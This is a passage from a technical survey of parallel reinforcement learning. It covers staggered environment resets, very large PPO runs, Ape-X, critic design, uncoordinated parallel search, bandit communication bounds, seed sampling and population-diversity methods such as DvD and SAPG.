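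If this explanation is right, staggered starts should matter less as rollouts grow longer, and not at all when a rollout covers the whole episode. Bharthulwar and colleagues tested this on a task in which a robot stacks one cube on another in 100-step episodes. They trained each configuration three times, for 100 million steps each time.

| Rollout length | Final reward, synchronised | Final reward, staggered | Million steps to 75% success, synchronised | Million steps to 75% success, staggered |
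|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 35.8 | 16.2 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 18.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 24.1 | 23.2 |
| 64 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 49.6 | 49.6 |

Staggering more than halves the number of steps needed with rollouts of 8, but makes little difference with rollouts of 16 or more. With rollouts of four steps or fewer, neither version reached 75% success. Using longer rollouts instead of staggering delays each update. Staggered training reached the target in about 17 minutes with rollouts of 8 and about 43 minutes with rollouts of 100.

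Synchronised batches do damage partly by making the agent forget. In a small test problem with episodes of 200 steps and rollouts of 5, synchronised starts meant that every environment restarted together every 40 updates. The learner's error in predicting reward jumped to more than 80 at updates 40, 80 and 120, whereas with staggered starts it never went above 2.5. The agent's accuracy on each part of the task fell on average 0.21 below its earlier best with synchronised starts, and 0.015 below it with staggered ones. The synchronised batches were therefore more harmful than duplicates, which merely add nothing, because a batch that covers only one part of the task also pulls the policy away from what it had learned about the other parts.

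Synchronisation can also make it look as though adding more copies of a single policy brings in no more useful experience. On the cube task, the time needed to reach 70% success stopped improving beyond about 1,024 synchronised environments. On a task in which a humanoid robot carries a box, that time was much longer at 6,144. With staggered starts, it kept falling on both tasks, even beyond 6,000 environments. Someone who saw only the synchronised runs might have wrongly concluded that the copies needed different policies.

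In some tasks, the copies spread out without staggering. It made no difference to a humanoid learning to walk, even though its episodes of 1,000 steps were much longer than its rollouts of 64. The humanoid falls at unpredictable moments, so its environments restart at different times and are soon at different points in their episodes. In the small test problems, by contrast, random starting positions added variety only at the beginning of each cycle.

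### A million copies of one policy

Training often stalls well below the best achievable performance. Beukman and colleagues attribute this to overly large policy updates rather than to copies that no longer bring back anything new. They compare each round of PPO to one step of an optimiser that follows a noisy signal. The step size is how far the policy moves in a round, and the noise comes from estimating the right direction from a limited batch. If the step is too large for the amount of noise, the policy keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it.

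The first tests used 2,048 environments and 512 simulated robot bodies that each had to move to a target. PPO limits how far a new policy can stray from an earlier reference policy, and an older reference leads to smaller steps. When the reference was on average 8 learner updates old, performance levelled off early. When it was 256 updates old, performance reached a much higher level, and when it was 4,096 updates old, learning was too slow to finish within a billion steps.

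During the early plateau, the policy was still changing a lot from round to round, which fits jumping around better than being stuck. The most informative test changed the reference age partway through training. Agents that had stalled with an age of 16 resumed learning immediately when it was raised to 256, and they ended up performing as well as agents that had used 256 from the start. The opposite change brought good agents down to the lower plateau. The environments and the number of copies stayed the same, so a shortage of new experience can't have caused this plateau.

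Adding environments reduces the noise because each round brings more data. It also tends to shrink the step, because the reference policy is older in terms of data collected. On Kinetix, a large and varied set of two-dimensional physics puzzles, the standard setup with 2,048 environments stopped improving after about five billion environment steps and then got worse. With about a million environments on 128 GPUs, performance rose steadily up to a trillion steps. The gain was largest on the widest and hardest set of puzzles, while 65,000 environments seemed to be enough for the easiest.

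Several control runs with 8,192 environments suggest that richer experience explains at most part of the benefit of using a million. A lower learning rate avoided the early plateau, though the run would have taken impractically long to reach the same number of steps. An older reference policy raised performance and delayed the plateau, but searching through more candidate puzzles and keeping a larger stock of suitable ones did not prevent it.

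The two explanations overlap, though, because redundancy is one source of noise. Once correlated copies approach their ceiling of 1/*r* independent records, adding more barely reduces the noise. More environments can therefore end a plateau only if their records are reasonably independent. In Kinetix they are, since nearly every environment holds a different puzzle. Beukman and colleagues make this point, and cite the work on staggered resets as another reason their large runs did so well.

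If a learner has stalled because its updates are too large for the noise, smaller steps will help, as they did with the robot bodies, but smaller steps on the same kind of data won't supply a crucial experience that the pool lacks. Staggered resets are evidence that missing experience matters, because they improve results without changing the batch size or the settings that control the step, though some of that improvement may also come from less noisy updates. A cleaner test of the two explanations would compare a million copies on a few puzzles with a million copies on a million puzzles, using the same step size.

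All of these experiments used tasks with frequent rewards, so the agent gets feedback at almost every moment on whether it is getting closer. Beukman and colleagues leave to future work tasks with rare rewards and difficult exploration, where a copy has to find something unusual by chance before it gets any reward to learn from. Their result is about estimating well, as in the earlier flaky-test example, and leaves open how well copies of one policy discover things, as in the compiler-flag example.

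The same study also weakens one argument for giving the copies different policies. SAPG splits the copies into groups with separate policies, because its inventors found that a single policy yields largely duplicate data. It had clearly outperformed PPO on difficult robot-hand tasks with 24,576 environments, where each learning step averaged 98,304 records. Beukman and colleagues changed only the number of records per step, returning it to the simulator's usual 16,384. Both methods improved markedly and the gap between them narrowed, so some of the apparent disadvantage of identical policies had come from a badly chosen setting.

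### Storing records twice

A much older experiment tested whether repeated records can substitute for additional copies. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes Ape-X, a DeepMind system in which hundreds of actors play Atari games and send their records to one shared memory. A single learner uses the most surprising records to improve the network, and the actors fetch the latest version every few seconds.

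With 360 actors, Ape-X reached a median score of 434% of human performance over 57 games, compared with 223% for Rainbow, the strongest earlier agent that used the same settings for every game. Ape-X trained for half as long but used 114 times as many frames of play, and most of its gain came from collecting data faster.

Horgan and colleagues trained with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 actors for 35 hours on six games. Performance rose with every increase in the number of actors, even though the learner made the same number of updates each time. One possible reason is that more actors refill the memory faster, so the learner sees records from more recent versions of the policy. To test this, the team ran 32 actors and stored each record eight times, which made the data as recent as with 256 actors. Performance was worse than with 256 actors, so recency alone did not explain the gain, and copying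 records did not replace collecting new ones.

The actors in Ape-X did not follow exactly the same policy. They shared a network, but each had its own fixed probability of acting at random, ranging from 0.4 down to less than 0.001. Going from 32 actors to 256 filled in this range without widening it. Most of the advantage of adding actors probably came from chance differences between games played in much the same way, though the finer gradation may also have helped. Ape-X dates from a time when such systems had hundreds of actors rather than a million.

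### Letting the environments differ

Even if all the copies must follow one policy, a designer can put them in different environments. Many simulators now generate a new level for each copy, or vary physical properties such as friction and mass. The policy then meets thousands of situations at once, so it collects varied data even if it always reacts to a given situation in the same way. This also suits the usual goal of such training, a policy that works on levels it has never seen. In Kinetix, the training method concentrates on puzzles that the agent solves about half the time, because the agent learns little from puzzles it always or never solves.

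But variety of this kind can make learning harder. PPO and similar methods use a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect from each situation. They reinforce actions that turn out better than predicted and discourage those that turn out worse. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* that two environments can look the same to the critic but offer very different rewards, so the critic can only predict an average.

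One of their small examples has an easy and a hard environment, each with the same three possible actions. The actions earn 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in the easy environment, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in the hard one, so the same action is best in both. A policy that chooses among them at random earns 0.8 on average in the easy environment and 0.2 in the hard one, and a critic that can't tell the environments apart predicts 0.5 for both. Because the learner compares each reward with this prediction, it reinforces even the worst action in the easy environment, which earns 0.6, and discourages even the best action in the hard one, which earns 0.4.

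These mistakes cancel out on average. Liu and colleagues prove that in such simple problems the policy eventually reaches the same optimum whichever baseline the learner uses. But the policy learns from individual samples, so it can spend much of a finite run moving away from the optimum. Their remedy is to give the environment's index number to the critic but not to the policy, so the policy can still act in environments it has never seen.

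The copies were already collecting varied experience, but the learner was using it badly. On a walking task with unseen terrain, one new design of the critic raised the average score from 90.7 to 155.6, and another raised it to 190.4. Across all 16 Procgen games, with 600 unseen levels per game, the two designs raised normalised scores by 21.2% and 40.8%.

Varied environments are not always available. If a company wants its coding agents to repair one particular program, it can't replace that program with a thousand generated ones. It can divide the work, as Carlini did when he gave his agents different files of the Linux kernel, but only if the problem has parts that can be worked on separately. Even in varied environments, the copies won't try anything their policy rules out, such as a compiler flag that it never sets.

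## What does coordinating the copies' exploration add?

Coordination can at most recover what copies lose by acting at the same time. Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *Society of Agents*, point out that *n* copies that share their results after each episode never do better than a single agent that plays the same episodes one after another. How much coordination can recover depends on the problem. If the copies only have to search many separate places, private randomness already comes within a small factor of a perfect division of labour. Coordination adds far more when a discovery takes a long run of consistent choices, or when the copies have few chances to correct a choice they all made.

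### Searching without communication

Suppose again that a program accepts 1,000 kinds of input and that one of them crashes it. Ten copies each test one kind per minute until one of them finds the crash. If an operator gives each copy its own list of 100 kinds, the search takes 50.5 minutes on average. If the copies can't communicate and each picks at random among the kinds it hasn't tried itself, the search takes about 91 minutes on average. After *t* minutes, each copy has missed the crash with probability 1 − t/1000, so all ten have missed it with probability (1 − t/1000)¹⁰. Summing this probability over all the minutes gives the average.

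If *k* copies search *M* equally likely places, each in its own random order, they need about M/(k + 1) steps without communicating. A perfect division of the places would take about M/(2k), so searching without communication takes at most twice as long. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, prove that copies that can't communicate have no better rule than random order. This rule also handles failures well. If one copy stops working at the start, the nine remaining random searchers take 100 minutes instead of 91, whereas under a perfect division nobody ever tests the 100 kinds on the failed copy's list.

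Most searches begin with the likelier places. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, imagine an endless row of boxes in order of importance, one of which holds a treasure. A lone searcher opens the boxes in order and reaches box *x* at step *x*, and *k* searchers that divide the boxes among themselves get there *k* times as fast. Without communication, the best possible speed-up is

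(k/4) × (1 + 1/k)²

This speedup is 9/8 for two searchers, 4/3 for three and about 25 for a hundred. To achieve it, each searcher spends its first two steps on random boxes among the first k + 1, its next two on boxes it hasn't yet opened among the first 2(k + 1), and so on. With 100 searchers, box 1,000 comes within range only at step 19, and about 20 more steps pass on average before someone opens it. Searchers that divided the boxes would have reached it at step 10. Korman and Rodeh found that searchers can do better if they know the exact probability of each box, not just the order. For one family of gradually falling probabilities, large groups were between 2 and 3 times slower than a perfect division, rather than 4 times.

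These results assume that a copy can open any box at any time, that one look is enough to show what is in a box, and that the copies' random choices spread out across the boxes. A trained policy's choices may not spread out this way. In a small experiment in *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), the number of distinct paths found by independent samples from a language model levelled off at 11.

### When the copies have to walk

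An agent in a maze can only move to neighbouring places. In *Many Random Walks Are Faster Than One*, Alon, Avin and colleagues (2007) studied copies that start at the same point of a network and move to a random neighbour at every step. They analysed how long the copies take, together, to visit every point. If every point is linked to every other, *k* copies are about *k* times as fast as one. The speed-up is also proportional to *k* on expanders, which are networks with few links that still let a walker get anywhere quickly.

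On a ring, though, the speed-up grows only with the logarithm of *k*, so going from 10 copies to 1,000 roughly triples it. This is because all the copies start together and drift back and forth over the same ground. One random walker needs about 5,000 steps to visit every point on a ring of 100, while two copies that walk steadily in opposite directions need 50 steps each. Most of that gain comes from not turning round, which a single copy could also do, and the rest comes from going separate ways.

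Random copies can also be much more than *k* times as fast as one. Suppose that a long path joins two densely connected clusters, and the walkers start in the middle of the path. A lone walker enters one cluster and takes a very long time to leave. If the network has *n* points, a number of walkers proportional to log *n* is enough for some to enter each cluster, which cuts the time from the order of *n*² steps to the order of *n*. Such gains are possible because a lone random walk is a very poor way to search.

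### Noisy results and how often to share them

When a single trial doesn't show how good an option is, the copies also have to pool evidence. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, a set of options, or arms, each of which gives a noisy reward with an unknown average. For example, 10,000 copies might have to find which of 1,000 compiler settings is most likely to make a build succeed.

If the copies never communicate, each has to solve the whole problem alone, and a final majority vote doesn't help, because a vote is reliable only if many copies already have the right answer. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, found a better use for a single exchange at the end. Each copy picks 60 of the 1,000 settings at random, spends half its time finding the best of those, and spends the other half retesting that winner to measure its success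 rate precisely. The overall best setting is in the samples of about 600 copies, and at least 200 of them can be expected to vote for it. The copies then discard every setting with 100 votes or fewer and choose the remaining one with the highest average success rate.

Each copy works about a hundredth as long as a lone agent would, a speed-up equal to the square root of the number of copies. Hillel and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method with one exchange can do better in general. The population still does 100 times as much testing in total as the lone agent, because the copies can't drop bad settings together during testing.

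More exchanges fix this. After each one, the copies discard the settings that are clearly worse and divide the rest among themselves. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, give an algorithm for a fixed time budget whose speed-up with *s* exchanges is about the number of copies to the power s/(s + 1), again leaving out logarithms. For 10,000 copies this gives:

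| Exchanges during the search | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 460 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 3,600 |

The first few exchanges matter most. With *K* copies, a speed-up close to *K* requires on the order of ln *K* / ln ln *K* rounds, which grows very slowly. If the copies must reach a given accuracy instead of stopping at a given time, the number of exchanges depends on how small a difference they must detect. The method of Hillel and colleagues halves the tolerated difference after every exchange, so it takes about ten exchanges to tell apart settings whose success rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

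### Adaptivity, commitment and diversity

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy study agents that must both make long runs of consistent choices and learn from one another while they act. Many agents work in identical environments, act at random moments and share every observation immediately. Each agent has only one episode, so a large population helps only if early agents learn things that others can use before their own episodes end. They measure performance by the average regret per agent.

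The agents keep a common probability distribution over the environments they might be in and update it with each new observation. To act, an agent selects one environment that fits the evidence, works out the best plan for it and takes the first step of that plan. The methods differ in how the agent selects the environment. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy argue that an efficient method needs three properties:

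- Adaptivity: the agent uses new information as soon as it arrives.
- Commitment: it carries through a plan that takes many steps to reveal anything.
- Diversity: different agents pursue different opportunities to learn.

The obvious ways of extending single-agent methods to a population each lack one of these.

| How an agent selects an environment | Adaptivity | Commitment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
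| Draws one at random at the start of the episode and keeps it | no | yes | yes |
| Draws a new one at random before every action | yes | no | yes |
| Takes the most favourable one that the evidence allows | yes | yes | no |

An agent using the first method goes on looking for a prize even after the others have found that it isn't there. The second method, Thompson resampling, fails on a problem that Dimakopoulou and Van Roy call the bipolar chain. Every agent starts in the middle of a row of 100 rooms. One end gives a reward of 100 and the other a penalty of 100, and every other step carries a small penalty. The agents initially consider each end equally likely to hold the reward. Under Thompson resampling, an agent draws a new environment before every step, so it keeps going back and forth. Its chance of reaching either end within the 150 steps of its episode is about one in 10,000. In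 the simulations, the method's average regret did not improve as the number of agents grew.

The third method is an optimistic algorithm called concurrent UCRL. Its agents do well on the bipolar chain because they all walk steadily to the right, and reaching either end reveals which arrangement is the true one. But when there are several things to find out, their deterministic rule makes them all investigate the same one.

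Rewarding each agent for the novelty of its own visits doesn't guarantee diversity either. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026), simulated rovers trained this way in a shared environment clustered in the same regions.

### How seed sampling works

In seed sampling, Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's own method, each agent draws a private seed of random numbers at the start and never changes it. All the agents share the evidence collected so far and a formula that uses it to turn a seed into one possible environment. Before every action, an agent applies the latest version of the formula to its seed, works out the best plan for the resulting environment and takes one step. The agent then adds its observation to the shared evidence, which updates the formula.

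Suppose that the evidence about some reward amounts to a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. An agent with seed *z*, itself a draw from the standard normal distribution, then acts as if the reward were

μ + σz

Suppose the agents' shared belief about a reward has mean μ = 0 and standard deviation σ = 10.1, and each agent estimates the reward as μ plus σ times its own fixed seed. An agent with a seed of 1.5 estimates about 15 and pursues the reward, while an agent with a seed of −0.5 estimates about −5 and looks elsewhere. Another agent then collects the reward and reports −4, with a typical measurement error of 1. The mean moves to about −4 and the standard deviation shrinks to about 1, so the two estimates become about −2.5 and −4.5, and the first agent gives up its plan. Without that report, its estimate would have stayed at about 15 and it would have kept pursuing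 the reward.

Because z is standard normal, the formula reproduces the distribution that the evidence supports. A large group of agents therefore spreads its efforts over the possibilities roughly in proportion to how likely each is to be the best, which makes the exploration diverse. Each agent's fixed seed keeps it committed, while the changing μ and σ let it adapt.

Uncertainty about where an action leads needs a different formula. For each possible outcome of an action, the agent keeps a private list of random numbers. It adds up as many numbers from the list as it has recorded observations of that outcome, plus a few to represent the initial assumptions. The outcome's probability is this sum divided by the total of the sums for all outcomes. A new observation adds only one number to one sum, so the agent's model of the environment changes slightly instead of being resampled from scratch.

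On the bipolar chain, about half the agents head left and half head right. As soon as one agent reaches an end, those walking the wrong way turn round, and the episode is long enough for them to reach the other end.

### Ten chains

The problem that shows the value of diversity has ten parallel chains. All agents start at the same point, and each enters one chain and can't switch afterwards. After five moves, it reaches the end and collects a reward that depends on the chain. The agents know in advance only that the value of chain *c* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100 + *c*.

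Optimistic agents prefer the chain with the highest plausible value, which is chain 10 because its variance is the largest. Its standard deviation is only slightly larger than chain 1's (10.5 versus 10.05), but the difference is the same for every agent, so they all enter chain 10 until one of them reports what is at the end. Then those that haven't yet started go to chain 9, and so on.

The agents move at random moments, once per unit of time on average. With 100 agents, the fastest one reaches the end of its chain after about 1.3 units, and by then about 70 have chosen a chain. If all 70 are in chain 10, the other 30 learn the value of one chain and head for the next. With seed sampling, the 70 are spread over the ten chains, so the other 30 can soon compare several of them. A larger population helps optimistic agents mainly because its fastest member finishes sooner. With 100,000 agents,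 the first one finishes after about 0.27 units, when only a quarter have chosen a chain.

In the simulations, optimistic agents needed a population of 100,000 to reach the average regret that seed sampling reached with 100. Thompson resampling did as well as seed sampling here, because an agent that can't leave its chain stays on it whatever it draws next.

Part of this thousandfold gap comes from the design of the example. If the ten variances had been equal and the optimistic agents had broken ties at random, they would also have spread over the chains at the start. But real problems seldom have exact ties, and a deterministic rule makes every agent choose the same option even when it ranks only slightly above the others.

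A less artificial test used random networks of 100 points, each with about nine links, on which 10,000 agents looked for the most rewarding path of exactly ten steps. The rewards on the links varied widely, and the agents knew their distribution from the start. Optimistic agents, which lack diversity, had 49.9% more total regret than agents using seed sampling, and Thompson resampling, which lacks commitment, had 191% more. Losing commitment added almost four times as much regret as losing diversity because an agent that keeps changing its plan does badly on a ten-step path.

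### Seeds for neural networks

These problems are all small enough for an agent to keep a separate estimate for every link or state. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) extends the idea to neural networks, which can't be updated with such simple formulas. Each agent trains a network to predict how much reward each action will bring, using records from a memory that all the agents share. It adds a little random noise of its own to the reward in each record, and uses the same noise every time it sees that record. It also keeps pulling its network towards its own random starting values. Two agents therefore learn different things from identical data, while each agent interprets a given record consistently. Fitting to data with this added noise produces exactly the right spread of estimates for simple linear models,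 and approximately the right spread for neural networks.

In the test, a pole hangs from a cart, and the agent must swing it up by pushing the cart left and right. The agent earns a reward only while the pole is upright and steady with the cart near the centre. A hundred agents trained with a standard method, deep Q-networks with one random action in ten, earned no reward in 3,000 actions. Agents with seeds learned to balance the pole quickly, and their average reward rose with population size.

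This comparison doesn't show how much diversity contributed, because the standard agents also lacked commitment. Occasional random pushes rarely add up to a full swing, however many agents make them. A simpler version of the task, small enough for exact calculation, separates the effects better. In that version, the methods that lacked adaptivity, commitment or diversity each improved much more slowly than seed sampling as agents were added, or didn't improve at all.

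The neural-network experiment also suggests that a population doesn't need a different seed for every agent. To save computing time, the team trained at most 30 networks and assigned each agent to one of them at random. This did not noticeably reduce performance, even in larger populations.

Seed sampling assumes that all the agents face the same environment. Tse, Chan and Chen (2024), in *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, studied pendulums and carts that differ in a hidden factor, such as wind strength. Their method estimates this factor from each agent's records and has every agent learn mostly from others in similar conditions. At the start of an episode, each agent also draws a direction that biases its random exploration for a while. They found this especially effective when rewards were rare.

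### What the regret bounds prove

For several years, the only evidence for randomised agents of this kind came from simulations. In 2022, *Society of Agents* gave the first regret bounds, for agents that each draw one environment at the start of an episode and pool their records at the end. With *n* agents, the bound on regret per agent falls in proportion to 1/√n, and the bound on total regret matches the best guarantee for one agent playing all the episodes in sequence. The most general version of the theorem holds only while the number of agents stays below a limit that grows with the length of the run.

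Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration*, obtained the same rate for a method closer to the neural-network version. Its agents learn from records with added noise and don't model the environment. They keep only the latest episode's records, which divides the memory needed by the number of episodes but multiplies the regret bound by the square root of that number.

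Other bounds show that even randomised agents do worse when they act simultaneously. In *Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022), *N* agents act in parallel and update their policy once per round. The bound for short runs is worse by a factor of √N because all *N* agents follow a poor early policy before any of them can correct it. *Distributed Thompson sampling under constrained communication* (2024) considers agents that can communicate with only some of the others, and its bound depends on the largest group whose members can all communicate with one another.

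These results don't prove that diverse agents beat identical ones, because optimistic agents have good bounds too. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) gives a better guarantee for optimistic agents that share their data than for the same agents learning separately. Sharing accounts for much of the gain in all these theorems, so any benefit from diversity has to come from the rest.

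### Why one policy can still be enough

Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues proved that optimistic copies following one policy learn almost as efficiently as a single agent that plays all the episodes one after another, provided there are enough rounds. In Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's ten-chain problem, however, optimistic agents needed a population a thousand times as large as the competing agents did. Both results can be true because a copy in the theorem gets a fresh episode in every round, while an agent in the ten-chain problem chooses once and cannot change its choice.

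Suppose that 100 copies play the ten-chain problem in rounds, choosing a chain each round. Optimistic copies all enter chain 10 in the first round, chain 9 in the second, and so on, so they usually need ten rounds to test every chain. Copies with different seeds test all ten in the first round and can pick the best from the second. The best chain is worth about 16 on average and a random one 0, so each copy loses about 16 per round while exploring. The total loss is about 160 for an optimistic copy and 16 for a copy with its own seed.

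| Rounds played | Best possible total per copy | Share lost, optimistic copies | Share lost, copies with seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The optimistic copies have earned nothing on average after ten rounds, but few operators would notice the difference after 10,000. Adding more optimistic copies wouldn't help in this example, because they would all enter the same chain.

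*Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) bounds the regret of a method that draws one plausible set of rewards each round and has all the agents play the arm that looks best in it. With *A* arms, *T* rounds and *m* agents, the regret per agent is at most about √(AT/m) + A, leaving out constants and logarithms. For 10 arms and 1,000 rounds, the first term falls from 100 with one agent to about 3 with 1,000 agents, but the second stays at 10. The second term doesn't depend on *T* either, so it matters only in short runs.

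Diversity saves more rounds when the copies have many separate things to try than when each discovery depends on the one before. For example, a combination lock might have 20 dials with four positions each, and click whenever the next dial is right. A handful of copies can find one dial per round if they share what they heard after each attempt, but copies that must choose their whole sequences in advance have to guess among roughly a trillion (4²⁰) combinations.

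Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*. If an episode has *H* steps with *A* actions at each, exploring in ρ rounds, where ρ is less than *H*, takes on the order of A^(H/ρ) / ρ copies in the worst case. With 20 steps and four actions, that is about a trillion copies for one round, 520,000 for two and 260 for four.

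With *H* rounds, the required number of copies no longer grows exponentially. Barnea and colleagues sketch a simple scheme in which round *i* explores only step *i* of the episode, and the operator gives each copy a particular state and action to reach. With ten states, four actions and a tolerated error of 0.1, the scheme assigns 10,000 copies to each of the 40 state-action combinations, ignoring factors that depend on the length of the episode. If at least 100 of them reach their combination, they measure accurately what happens next. If fewer do, the chance of reaching it is below about 1%, so a mistake about it hardly matters.

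This divides the labour more deliberately than seed sampling does, and it doesn't depend on finding any reward. Barnea and colleagues observe that in an environment like the lock, where the only reward comes after the right sequence, an early parallel method that relied on the environment's own randomness would need exponentially many rounds to find any reward. They report a similar problem with seed sampling.

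## How are populations trained to explore differently, and what do they gain?

Designers can vary how often each agent acts at random, reward a population for behaving in varied ways, divide the environments among several policies, or reward all the agents jointly for spreading out across the possible situations. In most tests, the population did better than a single policy with the same amount of experience. The size of the gain is hard to judge because some of the single policies had poorly chosen settings, and the cleanest comparisons used only a few agents or very small worlds.

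### A different exploration rate for each agent

The simplest method gives all the agents the same network and changes only how often each one departs from it. Ape-X, the 2018 system with hundreds of actors and one learner, works this way. If the *N* actors have numbers *i* from 0 to *N* − 1, actor *i* picks a random action with probability

εᵢ = 0.4^(1 + 7i/(N − 1))

and keeps that probability throughout training. The exponent runs from 1 to 8, so the rates run from 0.4 down to about 0.0007. They are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which puts many actors near the bottom. With 360 actors, half act at random less than 1.6% of the time.

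The actor with the highest rate of random moves gets through 20 moves without a random one about once in 27,000 attempts. It rarely gets far in a game that punishes mistakes, but it constantly tries alternatives to the actions the network rates highest. The actor with the lowest rate gets through 20 moves without a random one 99% of the time, so it reaches the later stages. According to Horgan and colleagues, the low rates allow deeper exploration and the high rates prevent over-specialisation. One learner can use every actor's records because its method, Q-learning, estimates the value of an action regardless of which policy chose it.

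Horgan and colleagues tested how much the spread of exploration rates mattered by replacing the full range with six fixed values. The results were only slightly worse overall, so fine gradations matter little. The test doesn't show how much worse the results would have been with a single rate for every actor. One hint is that a version of Ape-X for simulated robots used the same amount of random noise for every actor and still improved as the number of actors grew.

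Varying the exploration rate also produces only limited diversity, because all the actors share the same preferred action in each situation. An actor with a high rate departs from these actions at random more often, but it does not follow a different strategy.

### Rewarding the volume of a population's behaviour

Agents can follow different plans if each has its own policy and training rewards them for being unlike one another. An older approach, novelty search, gives each agent a bonus for its average distance from the others in some space of behaviours. In *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) identify two problems with it. When each agent considers only its own bonus, the population can cycle through the same behaviours, with one agent abandoning a good behaviour to get away from its neighbours and another adopting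 it. The average distance can also be large even when several agents are nearly identical.

One of their examples shows the second problem. An agent makes two moves, each coded as −1 for left, 0 for down or 1 for right, and exactly five pairs of moves earn the top reward: (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1). If five agents each take a different pair, the population's novelty score, which is the sum of the distances between them, is 19.3. If the agent at (0, 0) instead copies the one at (1, 1), the score rises to 20.5 even though the population has lost one of its five solutions.

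Their method, Diversity via Determinants (DvD), measures the population as a whole. It takes a sample of states, 20 in most of the experiments, and lists the action that each policy would choose in each of them. This list, φ, describes the policy's behaviour. The similarity of two policies is then

k(φᵢ, φⱼ) = exp(−‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖² / 2l²)

where *l* sets how far apart two behaviours must be to count as different. The similarity is 1 for identical policies and close to 0 for very different ones. DvD arranges the similarities of all pairs in a square matrix **K** and uses its determinant as the diversity score.

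For two agents with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k². A similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75, and a similarity of 0.99 gives 0.02. If a third agent copies either of the first two, the determinant drops to zero, however far apart those two are. This is because the determinant measures the volume that the policies span, and a duplicate adds no new direction. The determinant is also close to zero when the policies are far apart but are all combinations of a few basic ones.

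The population as a whole then maximises a weighted sum, which *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as

J = (1 − λ) × (sum of the agents' rewards) + λ × det(K)

Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that in a small problem with enough equally good solutions, some positive weight λ makes this sum largest only when every agent has found a different optimal policy. If there are fewer good solutions than agents, though, the diversity term can push agents into bad ones. DvD therefore adjusts the weight during training, using a bandit that chooses between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 and favours whichever has more often improved reward.

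Most tests of DvD used evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a network's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. In this version, the agents share the diversity score but don't learn from one another's records. In one test, a wall stood between a moving point and its goal, so the point had to move away from the goal before reaching it. With five agents, DvD solved the task in all ten runs, while plain evolution strategies and novelty search never got past the wall. In another test, three agents controlled a simulated animal that could earn rewards for running either forwards or backwards, and DvD learned both.

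Encouraging diversity need not hurt performance much, even when a task has only one good solution. On four standard control tasks, DvD did only slightly worse than evolution strategies without a diversity term, except on a walking task where an agent can earn a moderate score just by staying upright, where it did better. Novelty search failed to learn on the four tasks.

The comparison that best isolates diversity used a simulated humanoid and a different version of the method, in which five policies added their experience to one shared memory. Each system was trained seven times, with one million total steps of experience per run. The median best score was 6,091 for five policies with the diversity term, 5,654 for five without it and 5,727 for a single policy. Standing still earns about 5,000. Five policies were therefore no better than one until training rewarded them for differing, so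 the extra networks did not cause the gain. The improvement was only 6 to 8%, but it took the humanoid from roughly standing to moving forwards.

These populations had three or five members, and it is unclear whether the determinant would work for thousands. If behaviour is a single number between 0 and 1 and *l* is a third, four evenly spaced agents have a determinant of 0.18, but ten have one below 10⁻²⁵ because neighbours are so similar. Real behaviour has many more dimensions, which leaves more room, and the humanoid version uses the logarithm of the determinant, which is easier to handle when the values are tiny. But a large enough population must contain near-duplicates, and these make the determinant tiny even if other members are still distinct.

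### Several policies and one leader

Singla, Agarwal and Pathak (2024) designed *SAPG* for far larger numbers of environments. They noticed that PPO's performance on robot-hand tasks stopped improving once the batch passed a certain size, and attributed this to how PPO picks actions. For each joint, the policy outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, then draws the action from that curve. Most draws fall near the mean, so many of the 24,576 robots do nearly the same thing.

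The robots' actions do differ. The harder tasks use an arm and hand with 23 joints, and two independent draws for all 23 typically lie almost seven standard deviations apart in total. But the robots share the same mean, which amounts to a common plan, and small random errors on each joint at each moment seldom add up to a different way of picking up a block.

SAPG (split and aggregate policy gradients) splits the 24,576 environments into six blocks of 4,096 and gives each block its own policy. One policy is the leader and the other five are followers. In each round, every environment runs for 16 steps, so each policy collects 65,536 records. The followers learn from their own records with ordinary PPO. The leader learns from its own records plus an equal number drawn at random from the followers' records, which is about a fifth of what they collected.

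The leader can't treat the followers' records as its own, because it would have chosen those actions more or less often than they did. SAPG corrects for this with importance sampling, which weights each record by the ratio

r = π_leader(a | s) / π_follower(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability density that a policy gives to action *a* in state *s*. An action that the leader would take half as often as the follower did counts half. PPO also limits how far one update can move a policy, so SAPG applies that limit relative to μ, the value of this ratio before the update. The leader maximises the average of

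min( r × A, clip(r, μ(1 − c), μ(1 + c)) × A )

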